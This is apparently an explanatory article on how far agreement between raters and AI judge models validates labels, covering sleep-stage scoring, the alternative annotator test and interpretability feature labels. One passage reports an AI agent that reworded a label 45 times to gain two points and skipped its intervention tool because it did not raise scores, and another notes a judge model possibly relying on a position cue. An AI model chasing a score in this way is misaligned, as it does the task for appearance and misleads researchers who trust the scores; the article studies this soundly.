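| Limb movements | 3.7% | 0.86 | 0.12 to 0.57 | 0.11 |

The crowd matched the panel on 93.5% of sleep stages, while single technicians matched it on 76% to 89%. Percent agreement again hides the differences when events are rare. For limb movements, CAISR matched the panel on 94.9% of epochs, but a program that never marked a movement would have matched it on 96.3%.

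Pooling helped most on the rare events, where single technicians did worst. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement between individual scorers is personal and cancels out in a large group. But part of the gap for limb movements has another cause. The three technicians normally followed a different organization's rules, which also count movements linked to breathing events, and Tripathi and colleagues think the technicians kept some of this habit despite being asked to use the AASM rules. Pooling more scorers from that laboratory would not have removed this part of the gap.

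The crowd and the panel still disagreed on the sleep stage for about 740 of the 11,400 epochs. With almost 7,000 votes per epoch, chance moves a vote share by less than one percentage point, so another crowd of the same kind would give the same answer on nearly all of these epochs. Most of the disagreement must therefore have a systematic cause, such as the two groups consistently interpreting a rule differently.

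High agreement between the crowd and the panel doesn't show that their answers are right, because both use the same manual and an arbitrary or mistaken rule would affect them equally. The crowd isn't fully independent of the panel either, because regular users had presumably learned from the program's feedback what the panel tends to choose. Several panel members also serve on the AASM's separate panel for certifying scoring software, so the panel's influence extends beyond the program. The recordings were unusually clean, so agreement on ordinary clinical recordings may be lower.

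### When to adjudicate, and what to keep

Raters should always answer independently first, because their votes can't be made independent again after a discussion. If the answers split and the likely cause is a careless mistake, collecting more independent votes takes less effort than a meeting. In the example with a 1% prior, three further yes votes would raise the probability from 6% to 95%. If the same raters are always the lenient ones, more votes would mainly measure how many lenient people are on the panel, so the group needs to discuss the rule.

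Discussion is expensive. Schaekermann and colleagues paid each expert $112.50, or $337.50 for a panel's work on one night, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues spent 72 cents on each label. No laboratory could adjudicate every text for millions of features. Adjudication makes sense for items that will serve as a reference for other raters, and for labels on which a serious decision depends, such as "indicates deception". A study of average label quality can usually use the probabilities instead. Adjudicators also need a limit on the number of rounds and permission to leave an item unresolved, since some items have no single right answer.

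Labeling projects should keep the original votes with the final label, whatever method produced it. Tripathi and colleagues had only the panel's final label and the crowd's most common one, so they could not tell whether the crowd had split almost evenly on an epoch or agreed almost unanimously. Keeping votes with rater identifiers also lets later researchers apply a different threshold, or estimate each rater's accuracy once more data exist.

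The experts' arguments are also worth keeping. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals received feedback on difficult cases. Those who also saw the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who learned only which of their answers were wrong.

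## When a model may replace human raters

At 72 cents per label, the price in Oikarinen and colleagues' study, human ratings for a million features would cost $720,000, so researchers have a strong reason to use a judge model instead. A model can stand in for a human rater if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Researchers have to measure both kinds of agreement on the same items, because easy items raise everyone's agreement. The model also has to meet this standard in each category, because it can match people on the common answer and miss the rare one.

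Whether a judge model can replace a human rater depends on how often the raters agree with one another, as well as how often the model agrees with them. Suppose the model matches the raters on 85% of texts. If the raters match one another on 84%, replacing one of them with the model does not reduce agreement. If they match one another on 95%, the model disagrees with them three times as often as they disagree with one another.

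### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model and at least three people rate the same random sample of items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person and the model with the remaining people. In this invented example, three raters apply the label "words for lateness", and rater A is left out.

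| Text | A | B | C | Model | A's match with B and C | Model's match with B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A book three weeks overdue | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| "Late afternoon" | no | no | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| A belated birthday card | no | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| A project "cutting it close" | yes | yes | no | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A bakery that opens at six | no | no | no | no | 1 | 1 |

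The model does at least as well as A on four of the five texts, so its advantage probability $\rho^f_A$ is 0.8. A also does at least as well as the model on four, so $\rho^h_A$ is 0.8 too. Ties count for both. With a real sample, the researcher runs a paired t-test for each left-out person $j$ to find out whether

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After correcting for multiple tests, they calculate the share of people against whom the model wins, and consider replacement justified if that share is at least half. They recommend testing on 50 to 100 items, though with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the best models usually needed 100 to 150 to pass.

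Because of the allowance $\varepsilon$, a model can "win" against a person and still be worse. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a model with an advantage probability of 0.75 could win against an expert with 0.90. Passing therefore means the model is good enough for its price. For a label such as "indicates deception", an $\varepsilon$ of zero would be more sensible.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and their results show why no fixed accuracy is enough. When raters had to name the relationship between two words, pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority on only 38% of items. It failed on a task where experts compared two chatbot conversations, even though it matched their majority on 68% of items. Those experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. The sample may explain part of that failure, since each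 expert rated only about 82 items and an inconclusive result counts as a loss for the model.

Success also varied within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on color features, such as a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge model might likewise pass on features about topics and fail on features about grammar, so researchers who pool the two could approve it for both.

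The basic test is too easy to pass when a label is rare. The raters in the earlier example answer yes to 1.7% of texts when 1% of them fit the label. A judge model that always answered no would differ from any one of these raters on only 1.7% of texts. The gap between the two advantage probabilities could not exceed 0.017, far below even the smallest allowance, so the model would pass. Calderon and colleagues saw a related problem when models rated machine-written summaries. The model whose ratings correlated least with people's (0.12) had the highest average advantage probability (0.62). They attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings and offer a modified test for such data. A simple safeguard is to run the test separately on texts that the remaining raters accept and on texts that they reject.

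The test also rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible result. A judge model that correctly rejected "late afternoon" when most raters accepted it would score lower.

Few people could rate every item in a study of hundreds of features. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a version of the test in which different people can rate different items. The procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if agreement with its ratings included is not meaningfully lower than agreement among the human ratings alone. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. Measuring agreement with a chance-corrected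 coefficient should also make it harder for a model that always answers "no" to pass.

### High agreement on predictions, lower agreement on scores

The user study in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest feature labeling has come to such a test. Three annotators each wrote labels for 30 features and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of texts, but each annotator's label scores correlated with the model's at only 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86.

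The 97.3% average match and the 0.74 correlation are compatible. A label's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are right, so one differing prediction changes it by 0.067. At a 97.3% match, about 12 of an annotator's 450 predictions differ from the model's. If those 12 fell on different features, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 across features. One changed prediction is enough to reorder scores that close together. GPT-5-mini therefore looks like a good substitute for these annotators in predicting activity, but a weaker one for deciding which of two labels is better.

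Rare categories probably don't explain the high match rate. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the label describes round shapes, and five of the 15 test texts mention something round. If a third of all answers were yes, a 97.3% match would correspond to a κ of about 0.94.

Jin and colleagues don't compare the annotators with one another, so their study can't establish that the model is interchangeable with them. GPT-5-mini would be the outlier if two annotators matched on 99% of predictions, but if they matched on 96%, it would be closer to each of them than they were to each other. The data for this comparison probably exist, because 30 features with 15 texts each make exactly 450 predictions, which suggests that all three annotators judged the same texts.

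Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5. The two models' scores for individual features correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, and both models ranked the five types of SAE in the same order. This agreement is useful evidence for comparing SAEs, the paper's main purpose, but weaker evidence that human raters would give similar scores, since two models from one company may share mistakes.

Other studies validate one automatic method against another. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, wrote a rule that picks out features tied to a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". They compared it with a judge model that wasn't shown the rule's results, and agreement (κ) averaged 0.83. This supports using the rule in place of the judge model, which is far more expensive to run, but it doesn't show that either could replace a human rater.

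### When the model accepts twice as many features

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) had people and a model independently judge the same features. They were looking for features that control personality traits in a small language model's output. For each of 723 candidates, they turned the feature up and down and collected the small model's answers to open questions. A valid feature had to leave the text coherent and shift it clearly along a trait, for instance from reserved to outgoing.

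Three psychologists judged every candidate separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. The judge model was Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Psychologists accept | Psychologists reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejects | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

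The model found 103 of the psychologists' 138 features, or 75%. Zhang and colleagues report this figure and conclude that language models are effective auxiliary tools, although precision still requires human oversight. The psychologists confirmed only 36% of the model's 286 choices. Choosing 286 candidates at random would have found about 40% of the psychologists' features, and 19% of the choices would have been right. The model therefore did about twice as well as chance on both measures.

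The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 candidates, so $p_o$ is 0.698. Chance agreement is 0.396 × 0.191 + 0.604 × 0.809 = 0.565, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.698 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.31$$

with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38. Before their discussion, the psychologists had an average Fleiss' κ of 0.74 with one another, and the lowest value for any trait was 0.63. The model was clearly not interchangeable with them. If anything, the comparison favors the model, because a consensus should contain fewer slips than one person's answers.

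The model would probably also fail the alternative annotator test. If each psychologist initially accepted about 19% of the candidates, a κ of 0.74 means that two psychologists agreed on about 92% of them. The model agreed with the psychologists' consensus on 70%. This 22-point gap is larger than the 20 points that Calderon and colleagues allow when a model replaces experts.

Much of the disagreement came from the model's leniency. It accepted 286 features, about twice the psychologists' 138, despite instructions to be conservative and to reject a feature when unsure. Even if those 286 had included all 138, κ would have been only 0.53. A stricter cutoff might remove many of the 183 false acceptances, but it would not recover the 35 features that the psychologists accepted and the model rejected.

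None of this shows how well the same model would do at detection, which means applying a label to a text. Judging whether five passages become steadily more outgoing is a different task and probably a harder one.

Zhang and colleagues responded with a final procedure in which the model labels every candidate and one psychologist audits its answers. Three psychologists decide uncertain cases, much as they did in the original comparison. This saves most of the expert time, but the published description doesn't specify whether the auditor reviews the model's rejections. An auditor who checked only the acceptances would read 286 cases instead of 723 and could never recover the 35 features the model wrongly rejected. These make up 8% of the rejections, so a random sample of 100 rejected candidates would contain about eight of them, enough to reveal the problem.

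### How sleep medicine admits scoring software

Sleep laboratories have faced the same decision with scoring software. Bakker and colleagues came close to an interchangeability test by measuring how well each scorer, and then the software, agreed with the other people on a panel. Many validation studies report weaker evidence. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* reports a correlation of 0.962 between manual and automatic counts of breathing events per hour and calls this near-perfect agreement. However, software that counted 20% too many events in every patient could have the same correlation.

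In the United States, scoring software needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the 510(k) route, the FDA decides whether a product is substantially equivalent to an existing device. According to AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program*, companies tend to rely in their applications on data they collected themselves, which may include small samples and routine cases. Steve Van Hout, the AASM's executive director, told Arnett of Sleep Review that the companies' tests varied widely and that nobody had clearly defined acceptable performance.

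The AASM therefore began its own pilot certification in 2023, for sleep stages only. It names the members of its reference panel, who had 12 to 39 years of scoring experience. The records were not public, which should have kept companies from training their software on them. To pass, software had to show accuracy "equivalent or better than human scorers", according to the AASM's announcement. The first program to pass, according to the AASM's *Autoscoring Certification*, was Philips's Sleepware G3 with Somnolyzer 4.0.2.0, from the product family that Bakker and colleagues studied.

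In 2026 the AASM replaced the pilot with a wider program.

| | Pilot, from 2023 | Program, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software scores | Sleep stages | Sleep stages, arousals, breathing events, limb movements |
| Test records | More than 100 | More than 140 |
| Reference panel | 9 technologists, 2 physicians | 14 technologists |
| Length of certification | 2 years | 3 years |

AASM's *Full PSG Autoscoring Certification Program* requires candidate software to have FDA clearance or a submission in process, and to be able to analyze raw, unscored recordings of a full night. A company can seek certification for all four tasks or for any of them separately. In October 2026 EnsoSleep 8.3 received certification for all four.

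Certifying each task separately makes sense because software can be good at one task and poor at another. CAISR, for example, agreed with the AASM's expert panel far better on sleep stages than on limb movements. The AASM also certifies a specific version for a limited time, so an old result does not cover a new version. Researchers who rely on a judge model need the same precaution, since a new model or prompt may behave differently.

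On its program pages, the AASM gives no numerical passing thresholds and promises only performance comparable to manual scoring, though it offers its detailed standards on request. Readers can't tell from those pages whether certified software matches an average scorer or a very good one, or how well it must do on N1, where human scorers agree poorly. Van Hout told Arnett that the minimum standard may have to rise as software improves.

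Penzel and Salanitro write in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* (2025) that certified software now performs on par with visual scoring. Younes, who helped found a company that makes such software, told Arnett that a person should still review its output before it goes to a doctor. Both can be right, because the software can match a technologist on average over a hundred records and still fail badly on an unusual patient.

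Certifying a model this way is harder for feature labels. A hundred records test all five sleep stages thoroughly, but a test of a judge model can cover only a small sample of feature labels. Passing would be evidence that the judge model applies labels as a person would for typical features of the kinds sampled, but it would not guarantee this for any particular label.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

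Human review protects against a model's mistakes only if reviewers judge for themselves. In the decision-support study of sleep staging described earlier, agreement between technicians (κ) rose from 0.35 to 0.77 when they could see an AI system's predicted stages. The technicians may have become more accurate, or they may have relied too much on the same suggestions.

To explain the whole rise in κ from 0.35 to 0.77, technicians' accuracy would have to improve from roughly 67% to 90%. This estimate assumes that the five stages are equally common and that technicians make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong stages. Such a large gain is hard to believe, because scorers in the AASM's testing program matched the majority on only about 83% of epochs.

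Anchoring could produce the same rise without any improvement in judgment. Suppose that each technician copies the suggested stage on a share $a$ of epochs, chosen independently, and scores the rest as before. If the system agrees with a technician as well as the technicians agree with each other, and everyone uses the stages about equally often, then

$$\kappa = 0.35 + 0.65\,a^2$$

and copying 80% of the suggestions is enough to reach 0.77. Both calculations are simplifications, and the truth is probably a mixture. Still, shared suggestions very likely account for a good part of the increase.

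Copying a model can make scores more or less accurate, depending on the rater and on what is being scored. If the three technicians in Tripathi and colleagues' study had copied CAISR's sleep stage on every epoch, their κ with one another would have been 1. The weakest would have agreed more with the AASM's panel, and the best less. For limb movements, copying CAISR would have made all three worse. Younes and Hanly's software-assisted revision also raised agreement, but it gave some epochs a stage that no technologist had chosen.

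A study has to measure accuracy against a reference that the model's suggestions didn't influence, such as scores from a panel that never saw the suggestions. It can also withhold the suggestions on a random share of items, or include some that are deliberately wrong and count how often people accept them. The last method measures anchoring most directly, because a reviewer judging independently should reject most of the planted errors.

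The psychologist in Zhang and colleagues' audit faces the same risk. Suppose the psychologist rejected only half of the model's 183 false acceptances and let the others pass out of deference. The final list would have about 194 features, just over half of them valid. Arbitration would not help, because other psychologists see only the cases that the first one marks as uncertain. Recording a judgment before seeing the model's answer would be safer. This takes little extra time when the task is a yes or no, and it keeps the human ratings usable for testing the next judge model. Ratings made after seeing a model's answer can't be used for that, because they already lean toward the model.

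## Why agreement does not make a label correct

Raters can agree for the wrong reasons even when they work independently. They may rely on the same cue in the test items or have the same reading habits, or the label may be so vague that almost anything fits it.

This is a bigger problem for features than for sleep stages. The scoring manual defines N3, so once well-trained scorers agree that an epoch meets the definition, there is little left to check. A feature label is a claim about a model, and it can be false even if every rater accepts it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis and distinguishes several claims that need different tests. For example, a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, change the sentiment of the output when a researcher increases its activation, or be part of how the model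 determines sentiment. Evidence that a feature does one of these things doesn't establish that it does the others.

### Cues in the test items

Software assembles the test items used to score labels, and how it assembles them can give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looked for such giveaways in fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The runs covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In a typical run, a judge model received a label and 25 short excerpts with some tokens marked. The feature was active in 20 of the excerpts.

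The software marks active and inactive excerpts differently. In an active excerpt, it marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's peak activation. An inactive excerpt has no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the 30% rule leaves unmarked, so inactive excerpts get more marks: 3.6 on average, compared with 1.9 in active excerpts.

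Suppose feature 4127 has an activation of 8 on "overdue" in "My library book is three weeks overdue", and of 1 on "three" and "weeks". All three tokens are active, but only "overdue" gets a mark. If the other active excerpts are similar, the inactive excerpt "The bakery opens at six" gets three marks. Anyone who notices the pattern can answer yes to excerpts with one mark and no to excerpts with three, without reading the label.

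Chen tested a rule that uses the number of marks in the inactive excerpts. It rejects every excerpt with that number and accepts the rest. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active excerpts accepted and the share of inactive excerpts rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 1,001 runs, the rule scored 0.969 and the judge models scored 0.838. The rule rejects every inactive excerpt by construction, so its only errors are on the roughly 6% of active excerpts that have the same number of marks.

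Two judge models that counted marks in this way would agree on every item and would each score 0.969, even if the label for feature 4127 were "bakeries". Van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of pipeline settings could not have detected this counting, because a cue present under every setting adds no variance.

Knowing the number of marks is a large advantage that the judge models didn't have. Chen therefore tried another rule that uses only the marks in a run and gives a yes when an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt. On 500 new features, this rule reached 0.902 and the judge models 0.844. On the 27 available runs for Gemma-2-2B, the comparison was inconclusive.

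The judge models seem to have made little use of the number of marks. They accepted active excerpts with the giveaway number about as often as other active excerpts. When Chen gave inactive excerpts the same patterns of marks as active ones, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70b's score changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue. Most of the stored excerpts have their strongest activation at the center, and Gemini accepted active excerpts 24 points less often when the central token had no mark. Excerpts without a central mark may also be harder to judge, though Llama had much less trouble with them.

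Chen's finding mainly concerns the level of a score. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can do better on the same items. Chen doesn't claim that published rankings of features are wrong. A test planned in advance, with 49 features and one judge model, found no evidence that the position cue had reordered the features. Nobody knows how sensitive that test was, so the cue may still have distorted rankings.

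Chen proposes two conditions that a score should meet before it counts as evidence for a label $e$:

$$\text{score}(f; e) > S_G \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f; \tilde{e}) \le S_G$$

Here $f$ is the judge model, $S_G$ is the best score on the same items among a chosen set of label-free rules, and $\tilde{e}$ is another feature's label. A judge model can meet this standard. On excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. A rule that always picked the central token scored close to zero.

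A test that doesn't use the label can have the same problem. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports an intruder test on features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given short stretches of chain with the active positions highlighted. Over 5,640 trials with 141 features, it found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A rule that compared only the kinds of amino acid at the highlighted positions found it 36.3% of the time. Seventeen features passed the test, meaning that the judge model found the intruder in at least 50% of their trials, and 16 of them also passed when the rule was used instead.

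The judge model's prompt included an instruction to start from the kind of amino acid, which probably encouraged this behavior. "Active on histidine" can be a correct label, but passing the test is little evidence that a feature responds to anything more specific, such as a site that binds zinc. Jedryszek and Crook checked such claims separately, by comparing written descriptions of the 17 features with curated protein annotations. Every description named the right kind of amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its context matched the annotations. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the other examples, so that a judge has to use the context.

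### Labels that fit many features

A vague label is easy to agree on, as the success of "depictions" for vision neurons showed. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann measured how often human labels fail to tell features apart, using 722 features from two language models. The features had been labeled in a project by Marks and colleagues, with only 235 distinct labels among them. "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature.

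McCann expresses the loss in bits. Singling out one of 722 equally likely features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, the labels supply on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

A label that belongs to only one feature supplies all 9.50 bits needed to identify that feature among the 722. The label "plural nouns" supplies only 2.84 bits, because 101 features share it and choosing among them takes another 6.66. Averaged over all 722 features, the label supplies 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features, and "plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of the missing bits.

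Detection can't reveal this problem, because the judge model handles one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of all 101 features well, each label gets a high score. Agreement between annotators can't reveal it either, just as it can't reveal a grammatical pattern they all overlook.

Many of these features may deserve the same label. Each SAE is specific to one place in a model, but the information that a noun is plural may persist through many layers. The 101 features come from 18 such places, and more than half of the repeated labels appear in at least two layers. McCann acknowledges that some repetition may reflect redundancy in the model. Features also have index numbers, so their labels don't have to be unique.

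This objection doesn't cover every case, because ten features labeled "she" come from the same layer and component. They presumably respond to different uses of the word, which the label doesn't distinguish. The annotators' own notes on some "plural nouns" features record distinctions of this kind, such as activity in algebra or in several languages. However, the project looked for features involved in grammar, so its collection probably contains more near-duplicates than a random sample would.

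McCann proposes discrimination scoring to test whether a label separates a feature from its neighbors. For a feature $f$, the researcher finds the $k$ other features whose active texts overlap most with its own. For each neighbor $g$, the researcher draws a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge model reads only $f$'s label and estimates the probability $J$ that $f$ is active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which it gives $t^+$ the higher probability:

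$$S_{disc}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Suppose the closest neighbor of feature 4127 activates on phrases about being early, such as "ahead of schedule". The label "expressions of time" fits both features equally well, so it scores about 0.5 on this pair. "Words for lateness" should score close to 1.

Discrimination scoring also deals with the objection about layers. If two features in different layers are active on exactly the same texts, there is no pair of texts to test, so the label's score doesn't fall. McCann also suggests an alternative that needs less computation, which is to divide a detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, even if the label were accurate for all 101 features. McCann hasn't yet tried discrimination scoring with a judge model, so how well it works in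 practice is unknown.

### Scores that penalize careful labels

A label can also score badly because it is more careful than the test allows for. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B. The first came from Delphi, the released software for Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. The second came from an AI agent that could test its ideas on new texts and intervene on the feature. Interpretability researchers wrote the third set after running similar tests by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and was the judge model for all three sets.

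| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The experts had the best overall score on only one of the 27 features. Taken at face value, the table shows that people who had studied a feature in detail described it little better than chance.

One explanation is that the judge model handles qualified labels badly. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also included "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. The label itself is unlikely to have caused this drop. Delphi's score implies that nearly all the active test texts contained "so far" and nearly all the inactive ones did not. A judge who applied the experts' label correctly would have accepted the same active texts, and would have gone wrong only on the occasional inactive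 text with one of the added phrases.

Another expert label described a feature by its effect on output, as predicting a next token related to applications. It scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's input scored 85.5%. A correct description of output adds little to a label's detection score. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they inspected are better described by their output.

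Parkhamchuk and Payne consider a second explanation, that the features limit how well any label can score. Many features may have no clean pattern that fits in a sentence. The best score from any of the three methods averaged 91.6% for features concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. The agent's scores correlated with Delphi's at 0.81, so both tended to score low on the same features.

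A ceiling of this kind may well explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse, since all three methods labeled the same features. That gap must come from the experts' labels or from how the judge model applied them. The "so far" example points to the judge model, but some of the expert labels may have been hard to use or wrong. One of them scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate in manual tests. A fairer comparison would have other people apply both sets of labels to new texts.

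The agent's behavior also shows how an explainer and a judge model can agree for the wrong reasons. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, it increasingly wrote Delphi-style labels because those scored well. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating the feature any further. It also rarely used its tool for intervening on features, because the results didn't improve its scores. Choosing labels by their score favors wording that suits the judge model, and the result can look like growing agreement about the feature.

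### Random networks and random directions

Features of an untrained model can get label scores similar to those of a trained one, so a high score does not show that the model has learned something. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70b wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more in small models.

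The labels of the random features may still be correct. A network with random weights responds to the same word fairly consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "late", and the label "the word 'late'" will predict its activity well. In support of this, Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks were typically active on only one or a few distinct tokens, whereas features of the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Fuzzing scores also fell nearly to chance when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different input each time.

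The result shows that a high score for a label, or agreement between judges about it, is poor evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. The label may still accurately describe the texts that activate the feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one variant, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The labels' detection accuracy averaged 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72 on a test of causal editing, in which researchers alter feature activations to change a fact in the model's output.

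"Close to random" makes these directions sound more random than they were. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to another direction that training pushes it toward. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change the directions substantially. The SAE could also learn when each feature should be active.

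Stricter variants did worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7 when Korznikov and colleagues froze the weights that determine when a feature is active. The score can therefore distinguish an ordinary SAE from a heavily randomized one, but not from one with moderately restricted directions.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although all four accounted for 71% of the variance. The directions they found were mostly the common ones. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations well and still miss most of the rare features.

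### New texts and near misses

A better test of a label uses texts that could prove it wrong. Detection usually compares texts that activate the feature with random texts that don't, and for a rare topic almost no random text fits the label. Detection therefore misses features that stay inactive on many of the texts their label describes.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for features that stay inactive on many texts that fit their labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. One of these features may activate only on texts about watermelons, which makes the label "watermelons" true of all of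 them, and still miss many other texts about watermelons.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitation. But 6% of high-scoring features may not be typical of a whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, because they were too rare or were no longer active when their examples were shortened.

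Near-miss texts are harder still, because they are designed to separate the label from a rival explanation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. These features might respond to reasoning or to words that often come with it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

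They first inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features activated, depending on the model, layer and data. For the rest, they had a language model write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind contained no reasoning but should activate the feature if a simpler explanation was right. The second kind paraphrased text that contained reasoning, changing the wording but keeping the reasoning. No feature they examined met all their criteria for a reasoning feature.

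The criteria were strict. Ma and colleagues inserted words in several ways and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes a response easier to find. Their results are evidence against the label "reasoning", but another label may still be right for each feature. For example, "the word 'wait'" is a good label for a feature that responds to "wait" wherever it occurs.

Which near misses to test depends on what the label claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still activate when the wording changes, but a feature for a particular word need not. For the label "words for lateness", one near miss is "late afternoon", which contains "late" but doesn't mean that anything is late. For the broader label "someone or something is late", a tester should also try "She took her seat twenty minutes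 after the curtain rose", which describes someone being late without using the word.

### Interventions at natural strengths

Texts can show when a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that a causal claim needs an intervention, because more measurements of the same activations can't provide the missing evidence. The strength of the intervention matters a lot.

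Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active on names the model doesn't know. Earlier researchers had found that turning it up makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this with a large increase, which raised the share of questions about unfamiliar names that the model declined from 33% to 79%. But that increase took the feature far beyond any value it has on ordinary text. When they set it to a high but natural value, the share rose by only 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

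They then took natural values from matched questions. Let $c_0$ be a question about a known name and $c_1$ a similar question about an unknown one, and let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the feature's values on them. If $Y(c, z)$ is 1 when the model declines question $c$ with the feature set to $z$, and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\rho_{install} = \frac{E[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}{E[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}$$

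is the share of the natural difference in behavior that the feature's value can produce by itself. The reverse swap, which puts $Z_0$ into $c_1$, gives the share that disappears without the value. Che and Li ran both swaps on single features and on whole directions, which they computed from the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. They also tested 147 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to agreement between subject and verb.

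| What they swapped | Share produced | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
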